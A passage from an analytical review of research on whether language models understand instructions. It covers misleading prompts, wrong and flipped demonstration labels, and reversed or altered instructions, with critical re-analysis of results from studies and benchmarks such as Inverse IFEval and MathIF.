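The similarity between the named task and the scored one may also matter. The students could adjust a paraphrase task into an entailment task, but they had to abandon a grammar task. The T0 models resemble the students in this respect, and ALBERT and T5 3B don't, since only the T0 models did better after training with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones.

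Webson and colleagues go further and say that instruction-tuned models largely match people in the few-shot setting, but a sample of eight students is too small to support that. They also agree with Lampinen (2022) that few-shot tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do. A model trained to continue all kinds of text may not treat a bare question as something to answer, and people in psychology experiments usually get practice trials before the real ones. These are good reasons to use few-shot tests to measure competence, but examples make it harder to tell whether a reader follows an instruction, because the reader can work out the right answer from the examples instead.

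### Wrong labels in the examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on the assumption made so far that labels reveal the scored task. They gave models 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, including RTE, and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, scores usually fell by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

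Random labels are still right about half the time when there are two possible answers, so making every label wrong is a stricter test. With every label wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from correct examples on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model chose its answer in the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the labels. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly indicate the kind of text the model will receive, the possible answers and the format that pairs them, and that the model then does a task it could already do. They suspect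 that instructions work in much the same way, and cite Webson and Pavlick's results as partial confirmation.

If they are right, a model could do well under a misleading prompt without inferring anything from the labels. A few passages followed by short statements and "yes" or "no" might be enough to make it perform the entailment task. This could apply to GPT-3, but it applies much less to the other models in the 2022 paper, which were trained on the correct labels.

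*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, argues that their averages hide large differences between datasets. The study varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracies. Over 17 classification datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by as much as 0.31 points on average. At that rate, going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a slight gain to a loss of about 80 points, which occurred with GPT-J on a hate speech dataset.

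That extreme case partly reflects an uneven dataset. When one answer is much more common than the other, reversing the labels also changes which answer the model sees most often, and the model may just copy that answer. With balanced examples on several uneven datasets, the effect shrank but did not disappear. It was 0.19 points for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.31 for GPT-J.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Min and colleagues often used the channel method, which scores each label by how probable the text is given that label, and *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* finds that this makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. Sensitivity was also low on tasks that a model could hardly do, because wrong labels can't lower a score much when it is already near chance. Including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

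More detailed task descriptions in the prompt made the models less sensitive to wrong labels, without lowering their accuracy. The descriptions therefore seem to have had some influence of their own, even in models without instruction tuning. Showing that their meaning was responsible would require a comparison with misleading descriptions of equal length.

### Flipped labels and larger models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples can make a model reverse its usual answers. They put 16 examples per answer in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. A negative review, for example, was labelled "positive". The test key kept the original labels, so with every label in the prompt flipped, a model that follows the examples perfectly scores near 0.

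The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in its examples to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%, so it behaved as if it followed the flipped examples on about 84% of the test cases. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3, even in its 175-billion-parameter version, fell only to about the level of guessing, which suggests that flipped labels disrupted its usual answers without making it reverse them.

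*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation in which smaller models rely on the most important features of a task, while larger ones also use less important ones. This makes larger models more responsive to the examples in the prompt, but noisy examples also hurt their performance more.

Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never went clearly below 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on the ordinary meanings of the answer words. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned series, followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model did.

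The same researchers also replaced the answer words with "foo" and "bar", much as Webson and Pavlick had used "cat" and "dog". On RTE, with eight examples per answer, the two smaller PaLM models and OpenAI's earlier code models were near chance. The largest PaLM model did well above chance, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. Larger models could therefore learn arbitrary labels for entailment from 16 examples without any instruction. The slow learning that Webson and Pavlick observed with arbitrary words was a limitation of the models they tested and is weak evidence about language models in general.

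### When examples contradict an instruction

Flipped labels conflict with what a model already associates with the answer words, but not with an instruction, because the prompts in that experiment contained only inputs and outputs. Research on conflicts has mostly not examined instructions. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge, which have received most of the attention, from conflicts among the examples, whose effect on reasoning it describes as underexplored. A misleading prompt with entailment labels is a different case, because the examples agree with one another but contradict the instruction.

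*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) reports that models can shift from following an instruction to following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction. A model's scores on standard capability benchmarks did not predict well how easily it shifted. If that result holds up, we can't assume that a stronger model will follow its instructions for longer or abandon them sooner.

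*IHEval* (2025) measured something similar in conversations. Models had a standing instruction from the developer about the format of their replies. They scored 79.6 when nothing conflicted with it, 68.9 when some of the earlier conversation did, and 59.5 when more of it did. The conflicting material included an earlier reply that didn't follow the instruction, which works rather like a bad example. But it also included requests from the user, and a model may have good reason to think that a newer request replaces an older instruction, so the whole decline can't be attributed to copying a pattern.

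Switching from the instruction to the pattern in the examples isn't in itself a failure of understanding, since the student with the paraphrase prompt did the same. It would be more informative to know how many contradictory examples a model needs before it stops following an instruction, and whether people need about as many. The 2022 experiment could not show this, because its examples always carried entailment labels. A fuller design would also include examples whose labels fit the misleading instruction. A model that still judged entailment after seeing those would be following neither the instruction nor the examples.

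## Instructions that reverse or change a familiar task

With a misleading prompt, the named task and the scored task often have the same answer, so Webson and colleagues had to pick pairs by hand for which the answers differed. A stricter test keeps the input fixed and instructs the model to change its usual answer by choosing a wrong option, giving the opposite sentiment or doubling the result. The experimenter still marks against the usual answer. A correctly changed answer almost never matches the usual one (doubling changes every number except zero). A model that can do the task and follows the instruction therefore scores close to 0, so a high score means the model didn't follow the instruction.

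The altered task is also hardly more difficult than the usual one, since anyone who can tell that a review is positive can answer "negative" instead. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model that can't do the usual task will score low whatever the instruction. The test therefore needs each model's score on the same items with the normal instruction.

### Early results with negated prompts

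Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, wrote negated versions of the prompts for nine datasets of commonsense questions, unfinished texts and factual questions. For example, they changed "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" to ask for an inappropriate ending. They marked the answers against the negated task, so a low score means that the model did not follow the negated instruction.

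The scores of GPT-3 and OPT, a similar family of open models, rose with the original prompts and fell with the negated ones as the models grew to 175 billion parameters. The average of the two stayed at about 50%. Jang and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and suspect that one rare word is less able to override the patterns learned from training text in larger models.

A simpler explanation for the same numbers is that large and small models alike ignored the negation. If a model picks the same option under both prompts and scores s with the original, it scores 1 − s with the negated one. The average is 50% for any s, and the negated score falls as s rises. Larger models may therefore have scored lower on negated prompts just because they got better at the usual task, without getting worse at reading negation.

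GPT-3 and OPT had no instruction tuning, so their failure to follow an instruction is not very surprising. But T0 and InstructGPT were instruction-tuned, and their scores fell with model size in the same way. Training small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered them on the original ones, again leaving the average near 50%. The models had apparently learned to choose the wrong option under either prompt.

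For comparison, three 13-year-olds answered 50 items with original prompts and 50 different items with negated prompts on each of three datasets. The best method that Jang and colleagues tried scored 31.3 points below the children, averaged over both kinds of prompt, which is a large gap even though three children are a small sample.

A year later, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to swap the names of two answers, for instance by answering "negative" for a positive film review. They used nine datasets, including RTE, and counted the swapped answers as correct. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 50% on average, which looks like guessing.

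GPT-4's drop in score varied widely between datasets. On one set of film reviews, it scored only five points lower than with the ordinary labels. On SICK, an entailment dataset, it scored 99 points lower, so it must have given the usual label for almost every pair. GPT-4 was equally uneven on the misleading prompts of 2023, following some completely and others not at all.

Li and colleagues suggest that swapping labels is harder for entailment because judging it takes more reasoning. Consistent with that, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its scores on the entailment datasets considerably, but its average over all nine datasets was still 24 points below its score with ordinary labels. Li and colleagues say that people could easily follow such instructions, but they did not test this on people.

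### Failure rates from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

The most direct evidence on size comes from *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, in which Farajidizaji and Raina (July 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used three tasks, with three datasets for each:

- In multiple-choice questions, the altered instruction asked for an incorrect option.
- In sentiment classification, it asked for the opposite of the true sentiment.
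- In arithmetic word problems, it asked for twice the correct answer.

Each instruction came in three wordings. In one multiple-choice version, the model was told to answer the question incorrectly. In another, it was told to work out the correct option and then choose an incorrect one. For multiple choice and sentiment, the researchers compared the model's scores for the permitted answers, as in rank classification. For arithmetic, they let the model write a reply and extracted the last number.

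Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. It counts only the items that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = items with the usual answer under both instructions ÷ items with the usual answer under the normal instruction.

Restricting the count this way prevents a weak model from appearing to follow the instruction just because it can't find the usual answer. The table gives the average failure rate over the three wordings.

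| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-M (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6% | 83.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 95.7% | 89.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 2.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
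| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The smallest model usually ignored the altered instruction, and the largest nearly always followed it. This is a much clearer result than comparing misleading prompts could give. On RACE-M, the 0.8B model answered 70% of the questions correctly when asked to. When told to avoid the correct option, it still chose it for almost all of those questions.

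The decline is uneven. Farajidizaji and Raina treat MultiArith as the main exception, because its failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B even though accuracy under the normal instruction rose from 78% to 97%. The 9B model failed on about 7 of 141 problems and the 27B model on about 31 of 175. The standard deviation across wordings also grew from less than one point to nearly nine, so the 27B model probably had more trouble with some wordings than others.

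Two of the sentiment datasets also had a reversal between 4B and 9B. On financial news the failure rate rose from 32.5% to 57.3%, but the 9B figure has a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. Three percentages can have that mean and spread only if one is about 6% or lower and the other two are at least 65%. The 9B model therefore followed one version of the instruction almost every time and mostly failed to follow two others that mean the same thing. If the researchers had used a single wording, they might have concluded either that the model reliably follows the instruction or that it usually fails to.

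On all three multiple-choice datasets, the failure rate rose from the 0.8B model to the 2B model. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. The 0.8B model got 65% of the ARC-C questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed among four options on the rest, about 18% of its correct answers were luck, compared with about 8% for the 2B model. A guess can easily change when the prompt changes, which can make it look as if the model followed the instruction.

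### What the failure rate counts

The 27B model's results on Rotten Tomatoes show why it helps to exclude the items that a model misclassifies. With the altered instruction, the model still gave the true label for 14.0% of the reviews, but its failure rate with misclassified reviews excluded was only 8.6%. Suppose the model classifies a positive review as negative. If it correctly follows the instruction to give the opposite label, it answers "positive", which raw accuracy counts as a failure because it is the true label.

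The size of this effect can be calculated from the published averages. Under the normal instruction, the model classified 92.0% of the reviews correctly. It failed to reverse its answer on 8.6% of those, which is 7.9% of all reviews. The remaining 6.1 points of its 14.0% raw score must come from the 8.0% it had misclassified, so it returned the true label for about three quarters of them. A model that made the same initial classifications and always reversed its answers would still have had a raw score of 8%.

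The failure rate has a different weakness because it counts any departure from the usual answer as success. A model that answers at random under the altered instruction would have a failure rate of 50% on sentiment, 25% on multiple choice and almost 0 on arithmetic, so rates for different tasks are not directly comparable. The 2B model's failure rate was 24% on two of the arithmetic datasets and 92% on ARC-C, but this does not establish that it followed the altered instruction more often on arithmetic. None of the paper's measures counts how often the model gave the doubled number, though it may have tried to double the answer and got the arithmetic wrong.

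The small models' failure rates on MultiArith are also based on very few answers, because under the normal instruction the 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems and the 2B model about 11.

Farajidizaji and Raina say in their discussion that the small models' failure rates approach 100%. That is accurate for sentiment and reading comprehension, but the 0.8B model's failure rate on arithmetic was about 60%. Unlike the other tasks, arithmetic does not require a false statement. Developers train models to give true answers, so a request for a wrong option conflicts with that training as well as with habit, whereas twice a number is just a different correct answer. This might partly explain the lower arithmetic rates, although random errors would produce them too.

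All the results come from one family of models, which makes the comparison of sizes cleaner but provides only weak evidence about models with other training. The researchers also turned off the mode in which Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before answering. Several wordings tell the model to find the correct answer first and then change it, but for multiple choice and sentiment the researchers read the answer from the first position of the reply. The models therefore had very little opportunity to work out the correct answer first, as a person could do silently.

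### Deliberate mistakes by stronger models

*Inverse IFEval* tests larger models, many of which reason before they answer. It has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories of unusual request, such as making spelling mistakes on purpose or writing code without comments. Another language model marks the replies. After the researchers tuned the marking, it agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

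The category closest to the reversal test gives the model a list of easy questions and tells it to answer a certain number wrongly. In one item, the model must answer ten questions, such as which planet is the largest, and get exactly five right. A high score in this category means that the model followed the instructions.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90.3% | 97.5% |
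| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, version without reasoning | 21.9% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 26.2% |

Reasoning seems to make a large difference, since the two versions of Qwen3-235B are the same size and differ by 37 points in English and 74 in Chinese. But these versions were also trained differently. The same paper includes a cleaner comparison, of models in the Qwen3 series with reasoning mode on and off, and the average over all eight categories was again lower with it off. Reasoning isn't enough, though, because GPT-OSS-120B also reasons and did badly.

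Reasoning may help partly by letting a model plan. To get exactly five questions right, a model has to choose which ones to miss and keep count, and a model that tries to comply but miscounts fails the item. A plain request for a wrong answer, like those given to Qwen3.5, requires no counting, so we can't infer from the results for reasoning how much the failure rates of the small Qwen3.5 models would fall if they were allowed to reason.

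The difference between languages is harder to explain. The English and Chinese items are translations of each other, yet the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B followed the instruction 36 points more often in Chinese. The model can clearly make mistakes on request, so a general inability to do so can't explain its low English score.

Scores for the whole benchmark are less useful for this purpose, because some categories contain no instruction that a model could disobey. In one category, the model sees a multiple-choice question with no correct option and is supposed to point this out. A model that picks the closest option instead has arguably done what the question asked.

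Ordinary tests of instruction following do not predict these results well. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, a widely used test of simple requirements such as length and keywords, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*.

GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, are the newest closed models in any of these studies. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so the table shows how the leading models performed about a year ago.

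### Instructions that change the form of the answer

In other tests, the model must still find the usual answer but present it differently. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) took questions from five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and told models to print the correct option in capitals, spell it backwards, or add one to it if it was a number. The models could reason before answering, but an answer was marked correct only if it exactly matched the altered one.

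Every model did much worse than when it only had to give the letter of the correct option. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average loss shrank from 90% of the normal score at 1.5B parameters to 53% at 14B and 37% at 72B. GPT-4o lost 36%. Results for Llama suggest that size eventually stops helping. The 70B model lost 52%. The paper lists a loss of 41% for the 405B model, but that model's losses in the five categories of instruction average 49%.

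Some of these losses occur when a model tries to follow the instruction but makes a mistake. Spelling a phrase backwards is a separate skill, and an answer with a slip gets no mark. To separate the causes, Murthy and colleagues wrote a program that recognises typical errors, such as giving the correct option unaltered (a failure to follow the instruction) or correctly altering a wrong option (a failure of knowledge). The program could classify about 80% of the errors. The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors than the others but still made many instruction-following errors.

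The benchmark also includes instructions that don't apply, such as "add one to the answer if it is a number" when the answer is a word. The model should then give the usual answer, but scores still fell by 5 to 20% in models of all sizes. A tendency to keep doing the familiar task can't explain the drop, because the familiar answer was correct. An unusual instruction can apparently disrupt a model even when it doesn't apply, much as the irrelevant remarks tested in 2022 disrupted T0++.

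This work is only indirect evidence that models pick the correct option even when told to do otherwise, though Farajidizaji and Raina cite it for that claim. Most of the instructions change how the model presents the correct option. The few that concern the wrong options tell the model to process them, for instance by sorting them, rather than just choose one.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions that leave the answer unchanged. Its benchmark, MathIF, consists of 420 mathematics problems with added requirements, such as a word limit, a ban on commas, a reply in Chinese or a fixed closing phrase. A program checks whether the reply meets them. Among 23 open reasoning models, the best met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. Such requirements don't conflict with solving the problem, so a model that breaks them may have forgotten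 them rather than fallen back on a default task.

Compliance is lower still when the instruction concerns the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF* (2025), researchers at Together AI and Stanford told open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which language, format or length to use while reasoning. The best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell as the problems became harder.

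### Whether ability and compliance rise together

In Qwen3.5, the largest model was the most accurate on all nine datasets and followed instructions most often on seven of them. On informal texts, accuracy in judging sentiment rose only from 88% at 0.8B to 90% at 27B, while the rate of failure to follow instructions fell from 96% to 3%. Since the small model judged sentiment nearly as well as the large one, something other than ability at the task must have made the large model comply.

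Similar accuracy can also come with very different failure rates at a single model size. The 4B model answered 91% of RACE-M questions and 92% of ARC-C questions correctly, but with nearly identical altered instructions, its failure rate was 81% on RACE-M and 36% on ARC-C. RACE-M puts a passage between the instruction and the question, which may weaken the instruction's influence, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

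With the added requirements of MathIF, size made less difference. These are the results for the Qwen3 models:

| Size | Solved correctly with no added requirements | Met all added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| 1.7B | 62.4% | 30.2% |
| 4B | 68.1% | 44.1% |
| 8B | 69.5% | 37.9% |
| 14B | 71.4% | 50.7% |
| 32B | 72.6% | 43.8% |

Ability rose at every step, but compliance fell twice, by six or seven points each time. With 420 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two and a half points, so the falls could be partly chance. Still, there is no sign of a steady rise in compliance after 4B.

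Comparing models of different sizes can't show what happens when a model gets better at a task without growing. Fu and colleagues tested this by giving four small models extra training in mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of problems on which it met all the added requirements fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. Compliance in the other three models fell by only one or two points, which could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues describe a general trade-off between intelligence and obedience, but only Qwen2.5-7B provides strong evidence of it in this experiment.

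They also found that models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Harder problems need more reasoning, so that correlation might only reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers made one small model continue reasoning each time it would have stopped, and its compliance fell as they did this more times. *Inverse IFEval* found that reasoning helped, but it compared some reasoning with none, so the two results are compatible. A model may need some reasoning to work out how to follow an unusual instruction, but lose track of the instruction if it reasons for too long.

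The effect of repeating the added requirements at the end of the reasoning supports that explanation. Repetition raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Like the survey participants who responded to the wording once they had to reread it, the model followed more instructions after seeing them again, so at least some of its failures came from losing track of an instruction it could carry out.

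## What a high score under a misleading prompt shows about understanding

Webson and Pavlick treat a significant gap in scores between instructive and misleading prompts as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. So in their table of results, they read every lack of a gap as a failure to understand how the prompts differ. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they accept that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, and that a person could understand an instruction perfectly and still score no higher with it, because the task is too hard or because the person ignores the instruction. If so, understanding doesn't strictly require a gap, and the question is how strongly the lack of one counts against understanding.

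### Understanding without a gap

If an exam page has the heading "Translate into French" above ten sums, a student who decides that the heading is a misprint will do the sums and get the same marks as she would under the right heading. She knew the heading was wrong because she understood it. Something similar happened in the undergraduate pilot by Webson and colleagues, where a student asked to judge grammar decided that the instruction might also cover the validity of the statement.

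We can use Bayes' rule to weigh the absence of a score gap as evidence of misunderstanding. Suppose a reader gives the entailment answer to every misleading item, on pairs where the task named in the prompt has the opposite answer. A reader who judges entailment well but mistakes each prompt for an entailment question would do this. Let r be the probability that a reader who understood the prompts would also do it. The answers then multiply the odds that the reader misunderstood by 1/r.

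The 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of r for people. By the two estimates given earlier, between one in eleven and one in three people judged entailment despite a misleading prompt, so the odds rise by a factor of between three and eleven. This is useful evidence but not proof. More items of the same kind add little, because a reader who disregards one misleading prompt will probably disregard the next.

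For a model, r could be much higher. If training has made a model so used to checking statements against passages that r is 0.8, the factor is only 1.25, and the lack of a gap provides almost no evidence about understanding. Whether the lack of a gap shows a lack of understanding therefore depends on how readily a model acts on instructions it understands.

### A gap without understanding

A program that understands nothing can also show a large gap. Suppose it judges entailment whenever the prompt contains a word such as "true", "infer", "imply" or "correct", and guesses otherwise. It would score well with most instructive prompts and about 50% with "Is this French?". T0++ partly resembles this program, since it did well with the question about what is "grammatically correct" and scored about 50% with the questions about French and sports news. But the program would also guess after the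 remark about Middle English inflections, where T0++ scored 72%, so reactions to a few words can't fully explain T0++'s scores.

One way to check whether a model responds only to single words is to scramble the instruction. If it does, it should do as well with the scrambled version as with the original. Webson and colleagues describe a study by Lampinen and colleagues (2022) that used this control on a different part of the prompt, the explanations that accompany worked examples. Real explanations helped models more than scrambled ones of the same length, so the benefit didn't come from the words alone. The study also found that models were much less sensitive to instructions than to explanations.

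A score well below 50% on pairs with opposite answers is better evidence of understanding than a gap in scores, because guessing or confusion can't produce a score that low. Of the four models in the 2023 experiment, only GPT-4 had a median well below 50%.

Webson and colleagues also note that Kojima and colleagues found several irrelevant and misleading phrases that worked badly on an arithmetic dataset. They reply that failing prompts are "orthogonal" to their argument, which rests on misleading prompts that succeed. This is consistent with treating a gap between scores under good and misleading prompts as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. It also means that no number of failing prompts could count as evidence that a model understands, so the argument depends on the claim that a gap is necessary.

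### Lack of ability

A lack of ability can't explain a high score under a misleading prompt, because a model that can do neither the scored task nor the one the prompt names has to guess. Webson and Pavlick answer the objection that models lack ability mainly with their few-shot results, where models scored only moderately below the best models trained on full datasets. The reversal tests are also evidence against this objection, since the smallest Qwen3.5 model could judge sentiment well but rarely followed the altered instruction.

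The objection has a stronger form, in which models reach good scores through shortcuts, such as counting shared words, and never judge entailment at all. HANS, the dataset that Webson and Pavlick used to test for this, targets three shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap* means accepting any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. This shortcut wrongly accepts "The driver thanked the singer" after "The singer thanked the driver".
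- *Subsequence* means accepting any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The dancers left" after "The manager near the dancers left".
- *Constituent* means accepting any complete phrase within the premise, such as "The guests arrived" after "If the guests arrived, the cook smiled".

Webson and Pavlick's evidence that models don't rely entirely on shortcuts comes from ALBERT, which they trained on a few RTE examples and then tested on HANS without further training. This is weak support for a claim about models in general, because ALBERT was the smallest model in the paper and they didn't report HANS results for T0.

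ALBERT did about equally well on HANS after training with instructive and irrelevant templates but worse after training with misleading ones, especially on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. On RTE, though, the extremely misleading templates had not lowered ALBERT's score at 32 examples. Two models can therefore have the same RTE score after learning somewhat different things, and equal scores on one dataset don't show that the wording had no effect.

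Part of the difference may come from the model following the prompts. Two of the five moderately misleading templates ask whether the texts share words. On the HANS pairs in question, the literal answer is "yes" and the entailment answer is "no", so a model that followed the instruction would be marked wrong. Separate results for each template would show whether this happened.

### Ignoring the prompt

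Webson and Pavlick respond to the suggestion that models ignore the added text by reporting that models learned more slowly with null and misleading prompts than with instructive and irrelevant ones.

The null prompts are the weaker part of this reply. In the few-shot tests, models generally did worse with them than with either instructive or irrelevant prompts. In the zero-shot tests, models also did worse with null prompts than with instructive ones, but T0 3B and T0 11B both averaged slightly higher with null prompts than with irrelevant ones. Layout also explains some of the few-shot difference. When the prompt had only a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, ALBERT, which fills in the blank, learned nearly as fast as it did with an average instruction, at least after 32 examples. A model could respond to the position of the texts and the blank without understanding any instruction.

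A comparison between two misleading templates is more convincing. "Is this French?" and "Is this grammatically correct?" have the same position, punctuation and first two words, but T0++ scored 29 points higher with the grammar question. It must have responded to the remaining words, although this doesn't show that it understood them.

That leaves selective compliance, in which a model follows some instructions and not others. Webson and Pavlick consider the possibility that a model uses a simple cue in the data because following the instruction takes more effort. They reply that every template came with the same training examples, and therefore the same cues, so cues alone can't produce differences between templates. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why most of the differences were so small, as they would be if the model relied mostly on cues.

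### Punctuation as a surface cue

In the punctuation experiment, ALBERT and T0 3B needed the quotation marks and question mark only with irrelevant templates, so punctuation seems able to take the place of instructive wording.

Webson and Pavlick suggest that a prompt's meaning might matter indirectly, by changing which features of the examples a model tends to learn from, even if the model doesn't interpret the prompt as a person would. Removing the marks from instructive templates improved T5 3B's results after 32 and 64 examples, so the pattern isn't universal.

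Quotation marks, rather than the closeness of the tasks, could also explain why the T0 models score higher with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones. Four of the five moderate templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks, and none of the extreme ones do. The zero-shot scores offer little evidence for this explanation. The one moderate template without quotation marks scored 70.8% with T0++, within the range of the other four (69.7% to 76.2%), and T0++'s highest-scoring misleading template, the one about grammar, has no quotation marks either.

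### Entailment as a habit from training

People judge entailment when they have no usable instruction, and Webson and colleagues call the same tendency in models "likely more a feature than a bug". A model could acquire this tendency from reading tests, without any entailment data. Those tests commonly include passages followed by yes-or-no questions, and checking a statement against the passage is usually the right way to answer them.

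If the habit explains high scores under misleading prompts, scores should be at least as high under irrelevant prompts, which contain no competing instruction. Two models scored lower. In the 2022 tests, T0++ scored about 50% with three of the five irrelevant templates but 78% with the misleading question about grammar. In the 2023 experiment, Flan-T5's median was 54% with irrelevant prompts and 80% with misleading ones, though this comparison is rough because the items differed and were few.

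In these cases the misleading question seems to have prompted the model to judge entailment. The model may treat almost any question placed between two texts as one about whether one text supports the other. Misreading the question in this way would be a better reason to doubt the model's understanding than a habit of judging entailment even when there is no question. But the model would give the same answers if it recognised that the question was about grammar and took it as a sign that the user wanted some judgement about the statement.

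### Whether instruction tuning made T0 "too robust"

Developers want a model to give the same answer however a user phrases a request. Sanh and colleagues had reported that instruction tuning made scores vary less between prompts. Webson and Pavlick confirm this but describe T0 as "somewhat too robust", because it also became less sensitive to changes that alter the request. They base this on tests that compare T0 with T5 models of the same size, using 16 labelled examples. The gaps below are differences between mean accuracies, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy with instructive templates.

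| Model | Spread | Gap, moderately misleading | Gap, extremely misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 11B | 8.2 points | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| T0 11B | 3.9 points | 1.0 point | 6.2 points |
| T0++ | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

The remark fits T0 11B with moderately misleading templates, where the gap nearly disappeared, but not with extremely misleading ones. There, the gap was almost as large as T5's and the spread was less than half of T5's, so T0 11B distinguished the unrelated tasks from proper instructions more clearly than T5 did. For T0++, the gaps and the spread shrank by similar proportions.

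T0 also needed the instruction less by this stage. T5 couldn't do the task without examples, so a good instruction could speed up its learning, whereas T0 11B already scored 76% with instructive templates before seeing any examples. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that T0++ showed the clearest ranking in the paper when given no examples. Their results therefore don't establish that instruction tuning in general makes models insensitive to what a prompt asks.

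If a model gives good answers whatever the instruction is, its users can't tell from those answers whether it follows instructions. They may find out only when they ask for something unusual. Webson and Pavlick argue that this false impression of compliance could be worse than having no instructions.

### The comparison with shuffled word order

Webson and Pavlick say their main argument has the same logic as several studies of shuffled sentences. Models in those studies succeed on scrambled input. Webson and Pavlick say people fail catastrophically on such input, so models must be processing language differently from people.

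*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested entailment models on sentence pairs with the words of each sentence in random order. The researchers made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with no word in its original position. They reasoned that a reader sensitive to word order should either call every shuffled pair neutral, since a jumble has no clear meaning, or guess among the three possible answers. A reader that uses the words but ignores their order would give the same answer as it did for the original pair.

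The models often answered correctly even when the words were shuffled. RoBERTa, a language model trained for entailment, got 90.6% of the normal sentence pairs in the MNLI dataset right. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the correct answer to at least one shuffled version, but someone guessing among three answers would almost certainly get at least one of 100 shuffled versions right. The averages are more informative. When RoBERTa had answered the normal pair correctly, it gave the same answer to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. When it had been wrong on the normal pair but right on at least one shuffled version, it was right on an average of 38.3% of the shuffled versions.

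Overall, RoBERTa was therefore correct on about two thirds of shuffled pairs. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), a later study with the same first author, reports a similar score of 68.1% for a model in this situation. Shuffling lowered scores by more than 20 points, so the models used word order, though less than one might expect.

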